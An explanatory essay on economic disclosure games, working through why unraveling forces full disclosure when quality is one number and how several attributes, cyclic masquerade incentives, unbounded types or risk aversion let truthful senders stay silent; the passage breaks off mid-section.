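# Why truthful senders can stay silent when quality has several dimensions

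## How disclosure unravels when quality is a single number

In economics, the study of voluntary disclosure concerns people who have evidence that others want to see but who don't have to show it. In the standard case, a seller knows how good a product is and a buyer does not. The seller can prove the quality or keep quiet, but cannot lie, perhaps because the law punishes fraud or because the buyer can check any claim after the sale. The best-known result in the field is that keeping quiet usually gains the seller nothing. Buyers take silence as bad news, so every seller with something better than the worst news discloses it. Economists call this unraveling.

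The idea grew out of the "lemons" problem, in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones pay a single average price, and owners of good products withdraw from the market. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, pointed out that owners of above-average products can certify them instead of withdrawing. Certification then "unravels from the top down". Dranove and Jin (2010), in their survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, credit Viscusi with the first use of the term. Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, brought the argument into finance, and two papers published the following year gave it the form on which most later work builds. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that it holds even for a monopolist. This was surprising because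 a good seller with competitors wants to stand out from the bad ones, whereas only buyers' suspicion pushes a monopolist to disclose. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, recast the argument as a "persuasion game" between a customer and a salesman who may conceal data but not misreport it.

### The model

The two players are a sender, who has the information, and a receiver, who hears a message from the sender and then acts, for instance by deciding how much to pay. The sender's type is everything the sender privately knows that matters to the outcome. In the simplest case, the type is one number, the quality of the product.

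A verifiable message can be vague, but a sender can use it only if it is true. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) formalizes this by giving each type *t* a set of available messages *M(t)*, so that a message *m* proves that the sender is one of the types that can send it. "The quality is 4" is available only to type 4, so it proves the type exactly. "The quality is at least 3" is available to types 3, 4 and 5. Silence is available to every type and proves nothing. Types that send the same message form a pool, and the receiver cannot tell them apart.

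The receiver starts with a belief about how common each type is and updates it by Bayes' rule. Here, that means she rules out the types that would not have sent the message and keeps the rest in their original proportions. Suppose types 1 and 2 are equally common and only they stay silent. When the receiver hears nothing, she gives each a probability of one half, so her estimate is their average, 1.5.

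In an equilibrium, nobody has a reason to change what they do or believe. Milgrom's version has three conditions. The receiver does what is best for her, given what she concludes from the message. Each type of sender picks the message that is best for him, given how she will respond. The receiver is right about which types send which messages. Game theorists call this a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, though Milgrom uses a similar but slightly stricter concept, sequential equilibrium.

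The first condition covers every message, including those that no type sends in the equilibrium. Milgrom describes a strange outcome that survives without this condition. The buyer resolves to ignore whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful, and neither gains by changing course alone. But a buyer who did receive precise proof of quality would be foolish to ignore it. The first condition therefore requires her to form a belief about any message that might reach her and to act on it. Her belief about a message that nobody sends is called an off-path belief. Bayes' rule cannot determine it, because there is no sender behavior to reason from. Her only constraint is that she must pick from among the types that could have sent the message.

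### From five silent types to one

In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) ran a laboratory version of the game that is small enough to work through by hand. A computer picks a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to the sender, who either discloses it or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. She earns more the closer her guess is to the truth, and the sender earns more the higher her guess is, whatever the number. If she can guess fractions as well as whole numbers, her best guess after silence is the average of the numbers on which the sender stays silent.

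If all five types stay silent, the receiver guesses their average, 3. Type 5 can do better by showing his number, which raises her guess to 5. Silence can then come only from types 1 to 4, whose average is 2.5, so type 4 now has the most to gain by showing his number. The same reasoning applies next to type 3 and then to type 2.

| Types still silent | Receiver's guess after silence | Type at the top of the pool | What it does |
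|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 | discloses |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 | discloses |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | discloses |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | discloses |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | indifferent |

The rounds are steps of reasoning that the players work through before anyone moves, and the game is played only once. The order in which types leave the silent group doesn't matter much. In the first round type 4 would also prefer a guess of 4 to a guess of 3, so types 4 and 5 could leave together, and the reasoning would reach the same end sooner. Type 1 gets a guess of 1 whether he speaks or not, because his silence also reveals his type.

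The chain cannot get stuck higher up, and Milgrom's proof for the general case is short. In any equilibrium, the receiver ends up with some guess *g(t)* when the sender is type *t*. Each type can always prove itself, so *g(t)* is at least *t*. The receiver's guess after any message is the average of the types that send it, so across all five types her guesses must average 3, as the types do. Since no guess is below its type, the two averages can be equal only if *g(t)* = *t* for every type. The proof doesn't depend on there being five types or on their being equally likely.

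Unraveling requires that the receiver's guess can match the average quality of the silent senders. Farina and Leccese note that unraveling is not the only equilibrium in the laboratory, where subjects could guess only whole numbers. If types 1 and 2 are both silent, guesses of 1 and 2 are equally good for the receiver. If she guesses 2, type 2 gains nothing by disclosing, so both types can stay silent.

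### Assuming the worst

Full disclosure depends on what the receiver would infer from silence. In the equilibrium where even type 1 discloses, silence never occurs, so her inference is an off-path belief. She must infer from silence that quality is 1, because any higher guess would give type 1 a reason to stay silent.

This is a skeptical belief, which attributes a vague message to the least favorable type that could have sent it. Grossman illustrates it with a seller of apples in closed boxes, each of which holds between zero and 100. Suppose the seller labels a box "at least six apples." A buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he may as well print the true number. Grossman stresses that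 buyers can reach these conclusions by considering who would profit from such a label, without any experience of this seller or of how well his past labels matched his boxes.

Hagenbach and colleagues generalize this idea. In their account, the receiver attributes a message to a worst-case type, one that none of the other possible senders of that message would want to be mistaken for. They find such types using what they call the masquerade relation, which records which types would gain by passing for which others. When quality is a single number that every sender wants the receiver to overestimate, the worst-case type in any set is simply the one with the lowest quality.

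If sellers voluntarily reveal everything, a law requiring disclosure is redundant. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, draw this implication from the two 1981 papers before challenging it. Grossman thought such laws unnecessary where disclosure costs nothing, and even harmful where they overwhelm buyers with irrelevant detail. He urged extreme caution about applying that conclusion where disclosure is costly.

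### What the argument takes for granted

The chain needs five things:

- Messages are free to send and provable. If type 5 could not prove his number, type 1 would claim a 5 as well, and the claim would be worthless.
- The receiver knows that the sender is informed. Milgrom's model is strict on this point, since his buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know" and so can always detect that something is missing.
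- The receiver draws the inference. If she went on guessing 3 after silence, types 1 and 2 would do well to keep quiet, and the chain would stop near the top.
- The sender's payoff rises with the receiver's estimate. A sender who would most like to pass for a 3 has no reason to leave a pool whose average is 3, even if his number is 5.
- There is a lowest type, where the chain can end. In Milgrom's game the buyer reads each report as the least favorable case it allows, and he notes that if some report has no least favorable case, the game has no sequential equilibrium at all.

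Unraveling can fail in two familiar ways that have nothing to do with the number of attributes. When disclosure is costly, only senders whose quality is above some threshold disclose, as Dranove and Jin recount. And if the receiver doubts that the sender is informed, a sender with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

Dranove and Jin's list of assumptions is longer, with eight entries. Some are about markets, such as the assumption that rival sellers don't interact strategically. Two others are that products differ along "a single, well-defined dimension of quality" and that consumers are all alike. The survey lists these two separately, but they are closely connected, which becomes clear when products have a second attribute.

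### Adding a second attribute

Suppose the product is a laptop with two attributes, battery life and screen quality, each either good (1) or poor (0). Economists call these vertical attributes because everyone wants more of both, whereas tastes differ on horizontal attributes like color. A type is now a pair of numbers, with battery life first. The pair (1,1) is better than every other, and (0,0) is worse than every other. The remaining two are (1,0), a laptop with a long-lasting battery and a poor screen, and (0,1), the reverse. Each is better than the other on one attribute, so the pairs alone don't determine which laptop is better overall.

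The two laptops can be ranked by weighting each attribute according to how much the receiver cares about it. Put a weight of *w* on battery life and 1 − *w* on the screen. The score of (1,0) is then *w*, the score of (0,1) is 1 − *w*, and the first laptop is better whenever *w* exceeds one half. Once everybody knows the weighting, the earlier argument applies again. Suppose *w* is 0.7 and the four types are equally common. The scores are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, so a pool of all four averages 0.5. When type (1,1) leaves, the average falls to about 0.33. Type (1,0) then leaves, and the average falls to 0.15. Finally, (0,1) leaves, and only (0,0) remains. If *w* is 0.3, the two middle types leave in the opposite order, but (0,0) is still the only type left.

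A long list of attributes does not by itself prevent unraveling. Quality was already a list of characteristics in Grossman's 1981 model. He assumed identical buyers, ranked the possible lists by what such a buyer would pay for each, and worked with that ranking. Milgrom's salesman may likewise hold many separate pieces of data, but they all bear on a single unknown quality. Milgrom also proved that if, for any two pieces of news, one is more favorable than the other or they are equivalent, then a single number can represent all of it. Unraveling depends on whether such a number exists and whether the sender knows it.

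Often the sender does not face a single, known weighting. Buyers may weigh qualities differently, so the same laptop has several scores at once, and Grossman conceded that his result is hard to extend to many types of consumers. Or there may be one receiver whose weighting the sender has to guess. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest*, Philip Bond and Yao Zeng observe that a sender who is unsure of the receiver's preferences can still rank the types by the payoff he expects from disclosing each. If he thinks *w* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, he expects a score of 0.6 from showing (1,0) and 0.4 from showing (0,1). If he cares only about that average, quality is again a single number and disclosure still unravels, so uncertainty about the weighting is not enough by itself to make silence worthwhile.

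When (0,0) is possible, the receiver can assume the worst about a silent seller by assuming that the laptop is (0,0). But suppose that every laptop at a given price trades one attribute against the other, so that only (1,0) and (0,1) exist. Then she can't tell from the lists alone which of the two is worse.

Full disclosure is an equilibrium if the receiver can interpret silence, and every other vague message, in a way that leaves no type better off sending it. It is the only equilibrium outcome if no group of types can stay pooled. When quality is a single number, both conditions hold, because skeptical interpretation sustains full disclosure and the top type's departure breaks up every pool. When quality has several attributes, the first condition can hold without the second. One interpretation of silence may be harsh enough that every type discloses, while another, equally consistent with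 how senders then behave, leaves a group of types content to stay silent.

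## When a worst type exists and when it does not

Suppose a receiver knows only that a silent seller has either (1,0), the laptop with the good battery, or (0,1), the one with the good screen. To make silence unattractive, she needs to know only whether the seller of one laptop would gain by being mistaken for the seller of the other, not which laptop is worse. The answer depends on the sellers' payoffs, and it can be clear even when neither laptop is better than the other on every attribute.

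Hagenbach and colleagues turn this observation into a general method. Their model allows for many informed players who exchange evidence and then all act, but the idea is easiest to follow with one sender and one receiver.

### Who gains by passing for whom

A sender of type *t* gets payoff *v(s|t)* when the receiver believes he is type *s* and acts on that belief. If she believes the truth, he gets *v(t|t)*. One can draw the masquerade relation as a graph, with a dot for each type and an arrow from *t* to *s* whenever *v(s|t)* is greater than *v(t|t)*.

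In the guessing game with the numbers 1 to 5, every arrow points from a lower number to a higher one. For the two laptops, suppose the receiver pays the score and puts a weight of 0.7 on battery life. Either seller would get 0.7 by passing for (1,0) and 0.3 by passing for (0,1), so the graph has a single arrow, from (0,1) to (1,0). If the weight is 0.5, the two payments are equal and the graph has no arrows.

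In the graph, a worst-case type in a set has no arrow coming in from another member of the set. Only arrows within the set count, because only its members could have sent the message. With a weight of 0.7, the worst-case type is (0,1), so the receiver can respond to silence as if the laptop were (0,1), and neither seller gains by staying silent. With a weight of 0.5, both laptops are worst-case types, and she can pick either.

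The arrows need not be transitive. If one type wants to pass for a second, and the second wants to pass for a third, the first may still not want to pass for the third. This never happens when quality is a single number that everyone wants the receiver to overestimate.

### Two conditions for full disclosure

Full disclosure also depends on what senders can prove. Each type needs a message of his own that nobody who wants to pass for him can send. Hagenbach and colleagues call a collection of such messages, one per type, an evidence base. An evidence base exists if every type can prove exactly what he is, but it can also exist when types can prove less than that.

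They illustrate this with three types. Type 1 wants to pass for type 2, type 2 wants to pass for type 3, and no type wants to imitate any other. Nobody can prove his exact type. Each can only rule out one of the other two or stay silent. Full disclosure is still possible. Type 3 proves that he is not type 2, the only type that wants to imitate him. Type 2 proves that he is not type 1. Type 1, whom nobody wants to imitate, stays silent. Each type sends a different message, so the receiver always learns the type. In a second version, type 3 can rule out only type 1, so type 2 can copy anything type 3 might send. Full disclosure is then impossible, even though type 2 can now prove his exact type.

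Under Theorem 1 of the paper, a full-disclosure equilibrium exists if and only if there is an evidence base and every available message has a worst-case type among its possible senders. The theorem restricts off-path beliefs by requiring that, after an unexpected message, the receiver be certain that the sender is one particular type.

Suppose both conditions hold, each type sends his message from the evidence base, and the receiver attributes any other message to a worst-case type. Then a sender gains nothing by deviating. If he copies another type's message, the receiver takes him for a type he does not want to be taken for. If he sends a message outside the evidence base, she treats him as a worst-case type, which is no better for him than the truth. Now suppose some message has no worst-case type. Whichever type the receiver infers from that message, another type who can send it wants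 to be taken for the inferred type, so he will send it.

Giving senders more messages can therefore prevent full disclosure. In another example in the paper, four types have four messages among them, and full disclosure is an equilibrium. It is no longer an equilibrium after adding a fifth message that proves only that the sender is type 2, 3 or 4, because those three types have no worst-case type among themselves.

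### Cycles

By Proposition 1, every finite set of types has a worst-case type exactly when the masquerade graph has no cycle, that is, when no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. One can therefore test the graph once instead of checking every set of types separately.

Every type in a cycle has an incoming arrow from the type before it, so the types in a cycle form a set with no worst-case type. Conversely, any finite set with no worst-case type contains a cycle. Every type in such a set has an incoming arrow from another type in the set, so we can start at any type and keep stepping backward along these arrows. Because the set is finite, we eventually return to a type we have already visited, and the arrows followed between the two visits form a cycle.

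The proposition adds that a graph has no cycles exactly when the types can be numbered so that every arrow points from a lower number to a higher one. This numbering is a much weaker version of the single number on which unraveling relied, because it need not measure quality or how much anyone would gain. It only has to match the direction of each temptation, and the worst-case type in any set is then the one with the lowest number. When the graph has no cycles, full disclosure depends only on whether an evidence base exists, and extra messages are harmless. In the laboratory games of *Communication with evidence in the lab* (Hagenbach and Perez, 2018), receivers did better when the graph had no cycles.

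### Why more attributes don't create a cycle

Even when types have a long list of attributes, there can be a worst type, which gives the receiver a way to punish silence. Hagenbach and colleagues show this in a short remark. Suppose the payoff from passing for type *s* is the same whatever the sender's true type, so that *v(s|t)* = *w(s)*. A cycle through types 1, 2 and 3 would then require *w(1)* < *w(2)* < *w(3)* < *w(1)*, which is impossible.

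This argument applies whether a type is a list of two attributes or two hundred. The laptop sellers meet the condition because the price depends on which laptop the buyer believes she is getting, and a given price is worth the same to either seller. The sellers don't have to know the weighting. If they have the same beliefs about it and care only about the average price, they agree on which laptop they would rather the buyer believe they are selling. A buyer who knows their beliefs can treat the other laptop as the worst case.

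A cycle can arise only if the sender's preferences vary with his type. Suppose one seller's laptop has a good battery, the other's has a good screen, and each seller believes that buyers want whatever his own laptop lacks. Each then wants to pass for the other, which creates a cycle. The cycle comes from the sellers' disagreement about which laptop is better to be selling, not from the number of attributes.

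A worst-case type makes full disclosure possible, but other equilibria can also exist. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) study senders whose payoffs do not depend on their type, and give two examples in which full disclosure and pooling by all types are both equilibria.

### Three systems and three jobs

A small example shows what can happen when there is a cycle. A vendor supplies one of three systems, and the receiver assigns it to one of three jobs. System 1 is best at job 1, system 2 at job 2 and system 3 at job 3. The receiver earns 1 if she gives the system the job it is best at and 0 otherwise, so she chooses the job she thinks it is most likely to be best at.

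The vendor would prefer his system to get a different job from the one it fits. The jobs form a circle, with job 1 coming after job 3. Compared with the job that fits, he gains 1 if his system gets the job after it and loses *L* > 0 if his system gets the job before it. For example, the next job might pay better, and the previous one might embarrass him.

| Vendor's system | Payoff from job 1 | Payoff from job 2 | Payoff from job 3 |
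|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −*L* |
| 2 | −*L* | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −*L* | 0 |

The three systems are equally common, and each vendor can either prove which one he has or stay silent. Vendor 1 wants to pass for vendor 2, vendor 2 for vendor 3, and vendor 3 for vendor 1, so silence has no worst-case type. If the receiver concludes from silence that the system is 1, she assigns job 1, and vendor 3 gains by staying silent. If she concludes that it is system 2, vendor 1 gains, and if she concludes that it is system 3, vendor 2 gains.

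So she cannot enforce full disclosure by settling on one type. But she is free to remain unsure. If she thinks all three systems equally likely after silence, the three jobs are equally good bets and she may choose among them at random. Let *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ be the probabilities with which she assigns each job. The payoffs from silence are then:

- *q*₂ − *Lq*₃ for vendor 1
- *q*₃ − *Lq*₁ for vendor 2
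- *q*₁ − *Lq*₂ for vendor 3

If each probability is one third, all three payoffs from silence equal (1 − *L*)/3. Disclosure gives a vendor 0. When *L* is at least 1, silence gives no more than disclosure, so full disclosure is an equilibrium even though no worst-case type exists.

When *L* is below 1, the even mix no longer deters anyone, and no other mix can deter everyone. Across the three payoffs, each probability appears once with a plus sign and once multiplied by −*L*. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the payoffs add up to 1 − *L*, which is positive. At least one payoff must therefore be positive, so some vendor profits from silence whatever the receiver does, and no full-disclosure equilibrium exists.

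Total silence is an equilibrium in that case. If nobody discloses, the receiver still thinks the three systems equally likely, and she can assign the jobs evenly at random. Every vendor then expects (1 − *L*)/3, which is more than the 0 he would get by proving his system. When *L* is above 1, the three vendors' payoffs from silence add up to a negative number, so at least one of them would rather disclose, and total silence is not an equilibrium.

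The cycle is the same for every value of *L*. *L* affects the size of a vendor's loss from the job he dreads relative to his gain from the job he covets, which the arrows don't show.

The deterrent is fragile even when *L* is large, because it requires the receiver to assign each of the three jobs with positive probability. If she never assigned job 3, for instance, vendor 1 could stay silent without risk. She will randomize over all three jobs only if she thinks the systems are exactly equally likely. If she thought one system even slightly more likely, she would assign one job for certain, and one of the vendors would stay silent again.

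At every value of *L*, there is also an equilibrium with only partial unraveling, in which vendors 1 and 2 stay silent and vendor 3 discloses. When the receiver hears nothing, she thinks systems 1 and 2 are equally likely and can break the tie by assigning job 2. Vendor 1 then gets the job he wanted, and vendor 2 gets the same job he would have got by disclosing, so neither has a reason to disclose. Vendor 3 keeps disclosing because he would lose *L* by staying silent.

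Adding a worst type may not restore full disclosure, depending on what senders can prove. Suppose a fourth system is useless at everything, and a vendor gets no job and a negative payoff if the receiver thinks its system is the useless one. No vendor with a working system wants to be mistaken for that vendor, so silence now has a worst-case type. If vendors can only prove their exact system or stay silent, the receiver can assume that a silent vendor has the useless one, and full disclosure is an equilibrium again. But if vendors can also prove merely that their system is not useless, the three original vendors can all send that message. It has no worst-case type, so the original problem arises with that message instead of with silence. The laptop (0,0) would help a receiver in the same limited way if the sellers of the better laptops wanted to pass for one another in a circle.

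### Punishing silence without a worst type

The three jobs show that a receiver can sometimes deter silence with a response that fits no single type. Hagenbach and colleagues have their own example, which they call hidden bias. An adviser has evidence that favors policy A or policy B and a private bias toward one of them, which makes four equally likely types. He can prove which policy his evidence favors but not his bias. The receiver wants the policy that the evidence favors. The adviser gets a payoff of 1 from the policy he is biased toward and −1 from the other.

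Two of the four advisers have evidence that goes against their bias. Each would like to pass for the other, so silence has no worst-case type. No mixture of A and B can deter both from staying silent, because disclosing the evidence already gets each −1, the lowest payoff either policy can bring. But the receiver can also keep the status quo. Full disclosure is an equilibrium if she likes the status quo at least as much as a coin toss between the policies, and if every adviser likes the status quo less than the policy he is biased against. If either condition fails, she can at best identify the two advisers whose evidence agrees with their bias, while the other two remain pooled.

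Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, distinguishes a worst-case type from the more general worst-case inference, which is any conclusion that leads the receiver to an action no possible sender prefers to the one that sender would get by disclosing. His types and actions lie on a line, so a receiver who is unsure which of two types he faces may choose an action between them that suits neither.

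Suppose there are four types, 0, 3, 7 and 10. The receiver wants her action to match the type and chooses the average when she is unsure. Each sender wants the receiver's action to be as close as possible to a private target.

| Type | Sender's target | Type he wants to pass for | Distance from target if he discloses | Distance from target if she chooses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
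| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Every type has an arrow coming in, so there is no worst-case type. Yet a receiver who concludes from silence that types 3 and 7 are equally likely will choose 5, which all four senders like less than disclosing. This works because 5 lies between two separate ranges where senders' interests conflict. It would not work for the message "0 or 3," because the receiver must then choose something between 0 and 3, and every such choice is better than disclosing for at least one of those two senders.

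Mathis proves that, in the games he studies, full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if two conditions hold. Every provable set must have a worst-case inference, and each type must have a message of his own that proves a set in which he is a worst-case type. The second condition still refers to types because, in a full-disclosure equilibrium, the receiver correctly identifies the type of whoever sends an expected message, so her response can be a compromise only when the message is unexpected.

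Without a worst-case type, the receiver cannot enforce disclosure by literally assuming the worst about a silent sender. She may still be able to enforce it another way, depending on which actions are available to her and how much each sender would dislike them.

### Preferences that vary without forming a cycle

The graph can also be free of cycles when a sender's preferences vary with his type. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, extended Milgrom's result to many cases where the sender's preferred action depends on his type. In Mathis's medical example, a patient relies on a doctor's diagnosis to decide how much surgery to authorize. Both want more surgery the sicker the patient is, but the patient wants more than the doctor only when fairly healthy.

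A doctor with a mild case would thus like the patient to think it even milder, and a doctor with a severe case would like him to think it even more severe. If the diagnosis is vague, the patient can assume the case closest to the point where he and the doctor would agree. No doctor wants to be mistaken for one with that case, so the worst-case type here is the most moderate one.

For types with many attributes, Hagenbach and colleagues have two results. Proposition 4 concerns payoffs of the form

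*v(s|t)* = *f(s,t)* + *λ(t)g(s)* + *h(t)*,

where *f* is highest, for each true type, when the receiver believes the truth, and *λ(t)* is positive. One can read *f* as the sender's interest in having the receiver get it right. The function *g* is a prize for passing for type *s*, and *λ(t)* is how much type *t* cares about the prize. The last term depends only on the true type and so cannot affect whom he wants to pass for.

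This graph never has a cycle. Passing for another type always lowers the sender's payoff through *f*, so he wants to do it only if the prize is larger. Every arrow therefore points toward a type with a higher *g*. This holds even if types differ greatly in how much they care about the prize, as long as they agree on which types get more of it.

The paper gives the example of a sender who wants the receiver to act on the truth but also wants to look close to one of several social stereotypes. The stereotypes could also be the positions of lobbies that reward experts for favorable findings. The receiver can assume that a vague message comes from the possible sender who is furthest from every stereotype. If the senders have enough evidence, they then disclose everything, and the stereotypes don't influence what the receiver believes.

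Proposition 5 allows different types to want different things, within limits. Each type is a point *t* with one coordinate per attribute, and it has a bias *b(t)*, an arrow pointing from *t* to the type he would most like to pass for, *t* + *b(t)*. In the simplest version, his payoff is minus the squared distance between that target and the type the receiver believes in. Two conditions together rule out cycles:

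- The biases all point uphill on a single landscape. Formally, *b(t)* is the gradient of some function *φ(t)*.
- Biases that point inward do not overshoot. Formally, the matrix *Db(t)* + *I* is positive semidefinite, where *Db(t)* contains the rates at which the bias changes with each attribute and *I* is the identity matrix. With one attribute, this just says that the target never moves down as the type moves up.

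Under these conditions, when each type in any closed loop passes for the next, the gains add up to zero or less. A cycle would require every gain to be positive, so no cycle can exist.

In the paper's two-attribute example, *φ(t)* = ½(*α*₁*t*₁² − *α*₂*t*₂²), a saddle-shaped function. The bias is (*α*₁*t*₁, −*α*₂*t*₂), where *α*₁ and *α*₂ are nonnegative, so senders want to look more extreme than they are on the first attribute and more moderate on the second. The matrix *Db(t)* + *I* has 1 + *α*₁ and 1 − *α*₂ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The conditions therefore hold whenever *α*₂ is at most 1, no matter how strongly senders want to exaggerate on the first attribute.

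The types (0,1) and (0,−1), which here are points on these two scales and not laptops, show why moderation is different. If *α*₂ is 0.5, the sender of type (0,1) would most like to pass for (0,0.5). His true type is 0.5 away from that target and the other type is 1.5 away, so he prefers to be seen as his true type. If *α*₂ is 1.5, his target is (0,−0.5). His true type is then 1.5 away and the other type is 0.5 away, so he wants to pass for the other type. By symmetry, the other type wants to pass for him, and the two form a cycle.

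The landscape condition matters only when there are several attributes, because with one attribute any continuous bias is the gradient of some function. With two attributes, the biases can point around a loop. Suppose eight types are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and each has a bias of length 0.5 pointing counterclockwise, tangent to the circle. Each sender's true type is then 0.5 away from his target, while the next type counterclockwise is only about 0.36 away. So every sender would rather be taken for the next type than for himself, as in the example of the three jobs.

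Extra attributes allow some cycles that could not occur if types lay on a line. Hagenbach and colleagues show that when types do lie on a line and each sender's payoff falls steadily on either side of a peak, a cycle is possible only if two types want to pass for each other. The three vendors include no such pair, but they can still form a cycle because their jobs cannot be put on a line in this way. Whichever job goes in the middle is some vendor's least favorite.

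Full disclosure is an equilibrium even in the swirl if the receiver can compromise. Suppose her action is the average of the types she considers possible, and each sender can only prove his exact type or stay silent. If she regards all eight types as equally likely after silence, she chooses the center of the circle. That is about 1.12 away from every sender's target, much farther than the 0.5 he gets by disclosing, so no sender gains by staying silent.

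### When there is no lowest type

A worst-case type can also be missing when there is only one attribute and no cycle. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, consider a sender who always wants a higher action than the receiver would choose if she knew the truth. If the type can be any number, with no lower limit, full disclosure is never an equilibrium.

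Suppose types have no lower limit, the sender wants higher actions, and every type discloses. If the receiver heard nothing, she would still have to choose some action, perhaps the one she would take if the type were −1,000. A sender just below −1,000 would then gain by staying silent, because silence would get him a slightly higher action than disclosing his type. A harsher response would only change which senders gain. Being unsure of the type doesn't help her either, because she would still choose a particular action, and there are always types below the one that action suits. The same argument applies when the sender wants lower actions and types have no upper limit.

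This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, which concerns finite sets. Hagenbach and colleagues extend their results to infinite sets by assuming that the set of types able to send each message is compact, which on a line means closed and bounded. Every type can stay silent, so silence violates that assumption if types have no lower bound.

The condition is easy to meet when the scale has a lowest value. A box cannot hold fewer than zero apples, and a test marked out of 100 has a lowest score. But financial losses, or the harm a product might do, may have no obvious limit. When quality has several attributes, the condition fails if even one of them has no lowest value. Suppose a laptop's screen could be bad without limit, and the price a buyer would pay fell with it without limit, even below zero. Then whatever price she offered a silent seller, a seller with a bad enough screen would do better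 by staying silent than by revealing the truth, however good the battery.

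## Why a sender unsure of the receiver's weightings may stay silent

Laptop sellers who cannot predict the buyer's weighting still have a worst-case type, because a given price is worth the same to each of them. The buyer can therefore enforce full disclosure. Whether the sellers can also all stay silent depends on their attitude to risk. Silence generally gains them nothing if they care only about the average rating they expect, but they can sometimes all stay silent if they would accept a lower average for a safer rating.

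### The average-weight index

Suppose a type is a list of attribute values *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, and the receiver's weighting is a list *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ. Her rating of the sender is the sum of her estimates of his attributes, each multiplied by its weight. The sender does not know her weighting, but his beliefs about it are the same whatever his type. Let *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ be the average weights under those beliefs.

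A sender who discloses expects a rating of *a*₁*t*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*t*ₙ, his average-weight index. If he joins a pool, he expects the average index of the pool's members, because the pool's average attribute values replace his own in the sum. The member with the highest index therefore does better by disclosing, unless all the members are tied. The rest of the argument is the same as for the numbers 1 to 5.

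Ties matter more than they did with whole numbers, because very different lists can have the same index. If the average weights are one half each, (1,0) and (0,1) both have an index of 0.5. A risk-neutral sender, who cares only about his average rating, has no reason to prove which of the two he has. The receiver then learns the index but not the list, and the index is little use to her if she cares only about battery life. A small change in the average weights breaks the tie. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the pool is worth 0.50, and the sender with (1,0) can get 0.51 by proving his list.

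The argument also holds when the rating isn't a weighted sum, as long as the rating of a pool is the average of the ratings its members would get on their own. For example, a receiver who needs both attributes might multiply them. The sender can still calculate the average rating he would get by disclosing and use that as his index.

### Two lopsided types and a balanced one

A sender who is unsure of the receiver's weightings may stay silent if he is risk-averse. For example, suppose there are three equally common types, A = (1,0), B = (0,1) and C = (0.64,0.64). The receiver cares about only one of the two attributes, and the sender thinks each is equally likely to be the one. Her rating is her estimate of that attribute, and the sender's payoff is the square root of her rating. The square root makes him risk-averse, since he gets 0.707 from a certain rating of 0.5 but only 0.5 on average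 from an even gamble between ratings of 1 and 0.

Types A and B both face that gamble if they disclose. If they stay silent and C discloses, the receiver estimates each of a silent sender's attributes at 0.5. Her rating is then 0.5 whichever attribute she cares about, so A and B each get 0.707 and neither wants to disclose. C discloses because he gets √0.64 = 0.8 by doing so, compared with 0.707 from silence.

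Now add D = (0,0), as common as the others and worst on everything.

| Type | Payoff from disclosing | Payoff from silence if A and B are silent | Payoff from silence if A, B and D are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1,0) | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.577 |
| B = (0,1) | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.577 |
| C = (0.64,0.64) | 0.8 | 0.707 | 0.577 |
| D = (0,0) | 0 | (absent) | 0.577 |

With D in the pool, the receiver estimates each attribute at one third, so silence gives a sender √(1/3), or about 0.577. That is less than before but still more than the 0.5 that A and B would get by disclosing, so they stay silent. If everyone except D disclosed, the receiver could treat a silent sender as D. But when A, B and D are all silent, she must consider each equally likely under Bayes' rule, so the pool survives even though a worst type exists.

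A risk-neutral A would disclose rather than stay silent with B and D, because he expects 0.5 from disclosing and only 0.333 from silence. That would leave B pooled with D, where silence is worth 0.25 on average to B, so B would disclose too.

Bond and Zeng stress on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the sender can rank the types. That can't be the whole reason disclosure unravels when he is risk-neutral, because a risk-averse sender can rank them too. Disclosure is worth the same to A as a certain rating of 0.25, and the same to C as a certain rating of 0.64. Risk aversion changes how the value of a pool relates to the values of its members. In ordinary unraveling, a pool is worth the average of its members, so it can't be worth more than the best of them. Here A and B are each worth 0.25 alone but 0.5 together, because pooling insures them against the receiver's tastes.

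Silence insures a sender only if senders with opposite strengths also stay silent. If only A and D were silent, a receiver who cares about attribute 1 would give a rating of 0.5 and one who cares about attribute 2 would give 0. Silence would then give A a utility of about 0.354, so he would disclose.

Senders can do better by pooling than by disclosing for reasons other than risk. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a good before he sets a price. If she proves her exact value, he can charge that much. Suppose instead that buyers with values of 1 and 1.5 are equally common and say nothing. The monopolist earns 1 by charging 1 and only 0.75 on average by charging 1.5, so he charges 1, and the buyer who values the good at 1.5 keeps 0.5. She prefers silence even if she is not risk-averse, because disclosure would raise her price.

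### How much uncertainty the pool needs

Without D, any degree of risk aversion is enough to sustain silence, and A and B don't have to be equally common among silent senders. If nine in ten silent senders were type A, the receiver's rating would be 0.9 or 0.1, and silence would still give each sender an expected utility of about 0.63.

The pool that includes D is much more delicate:

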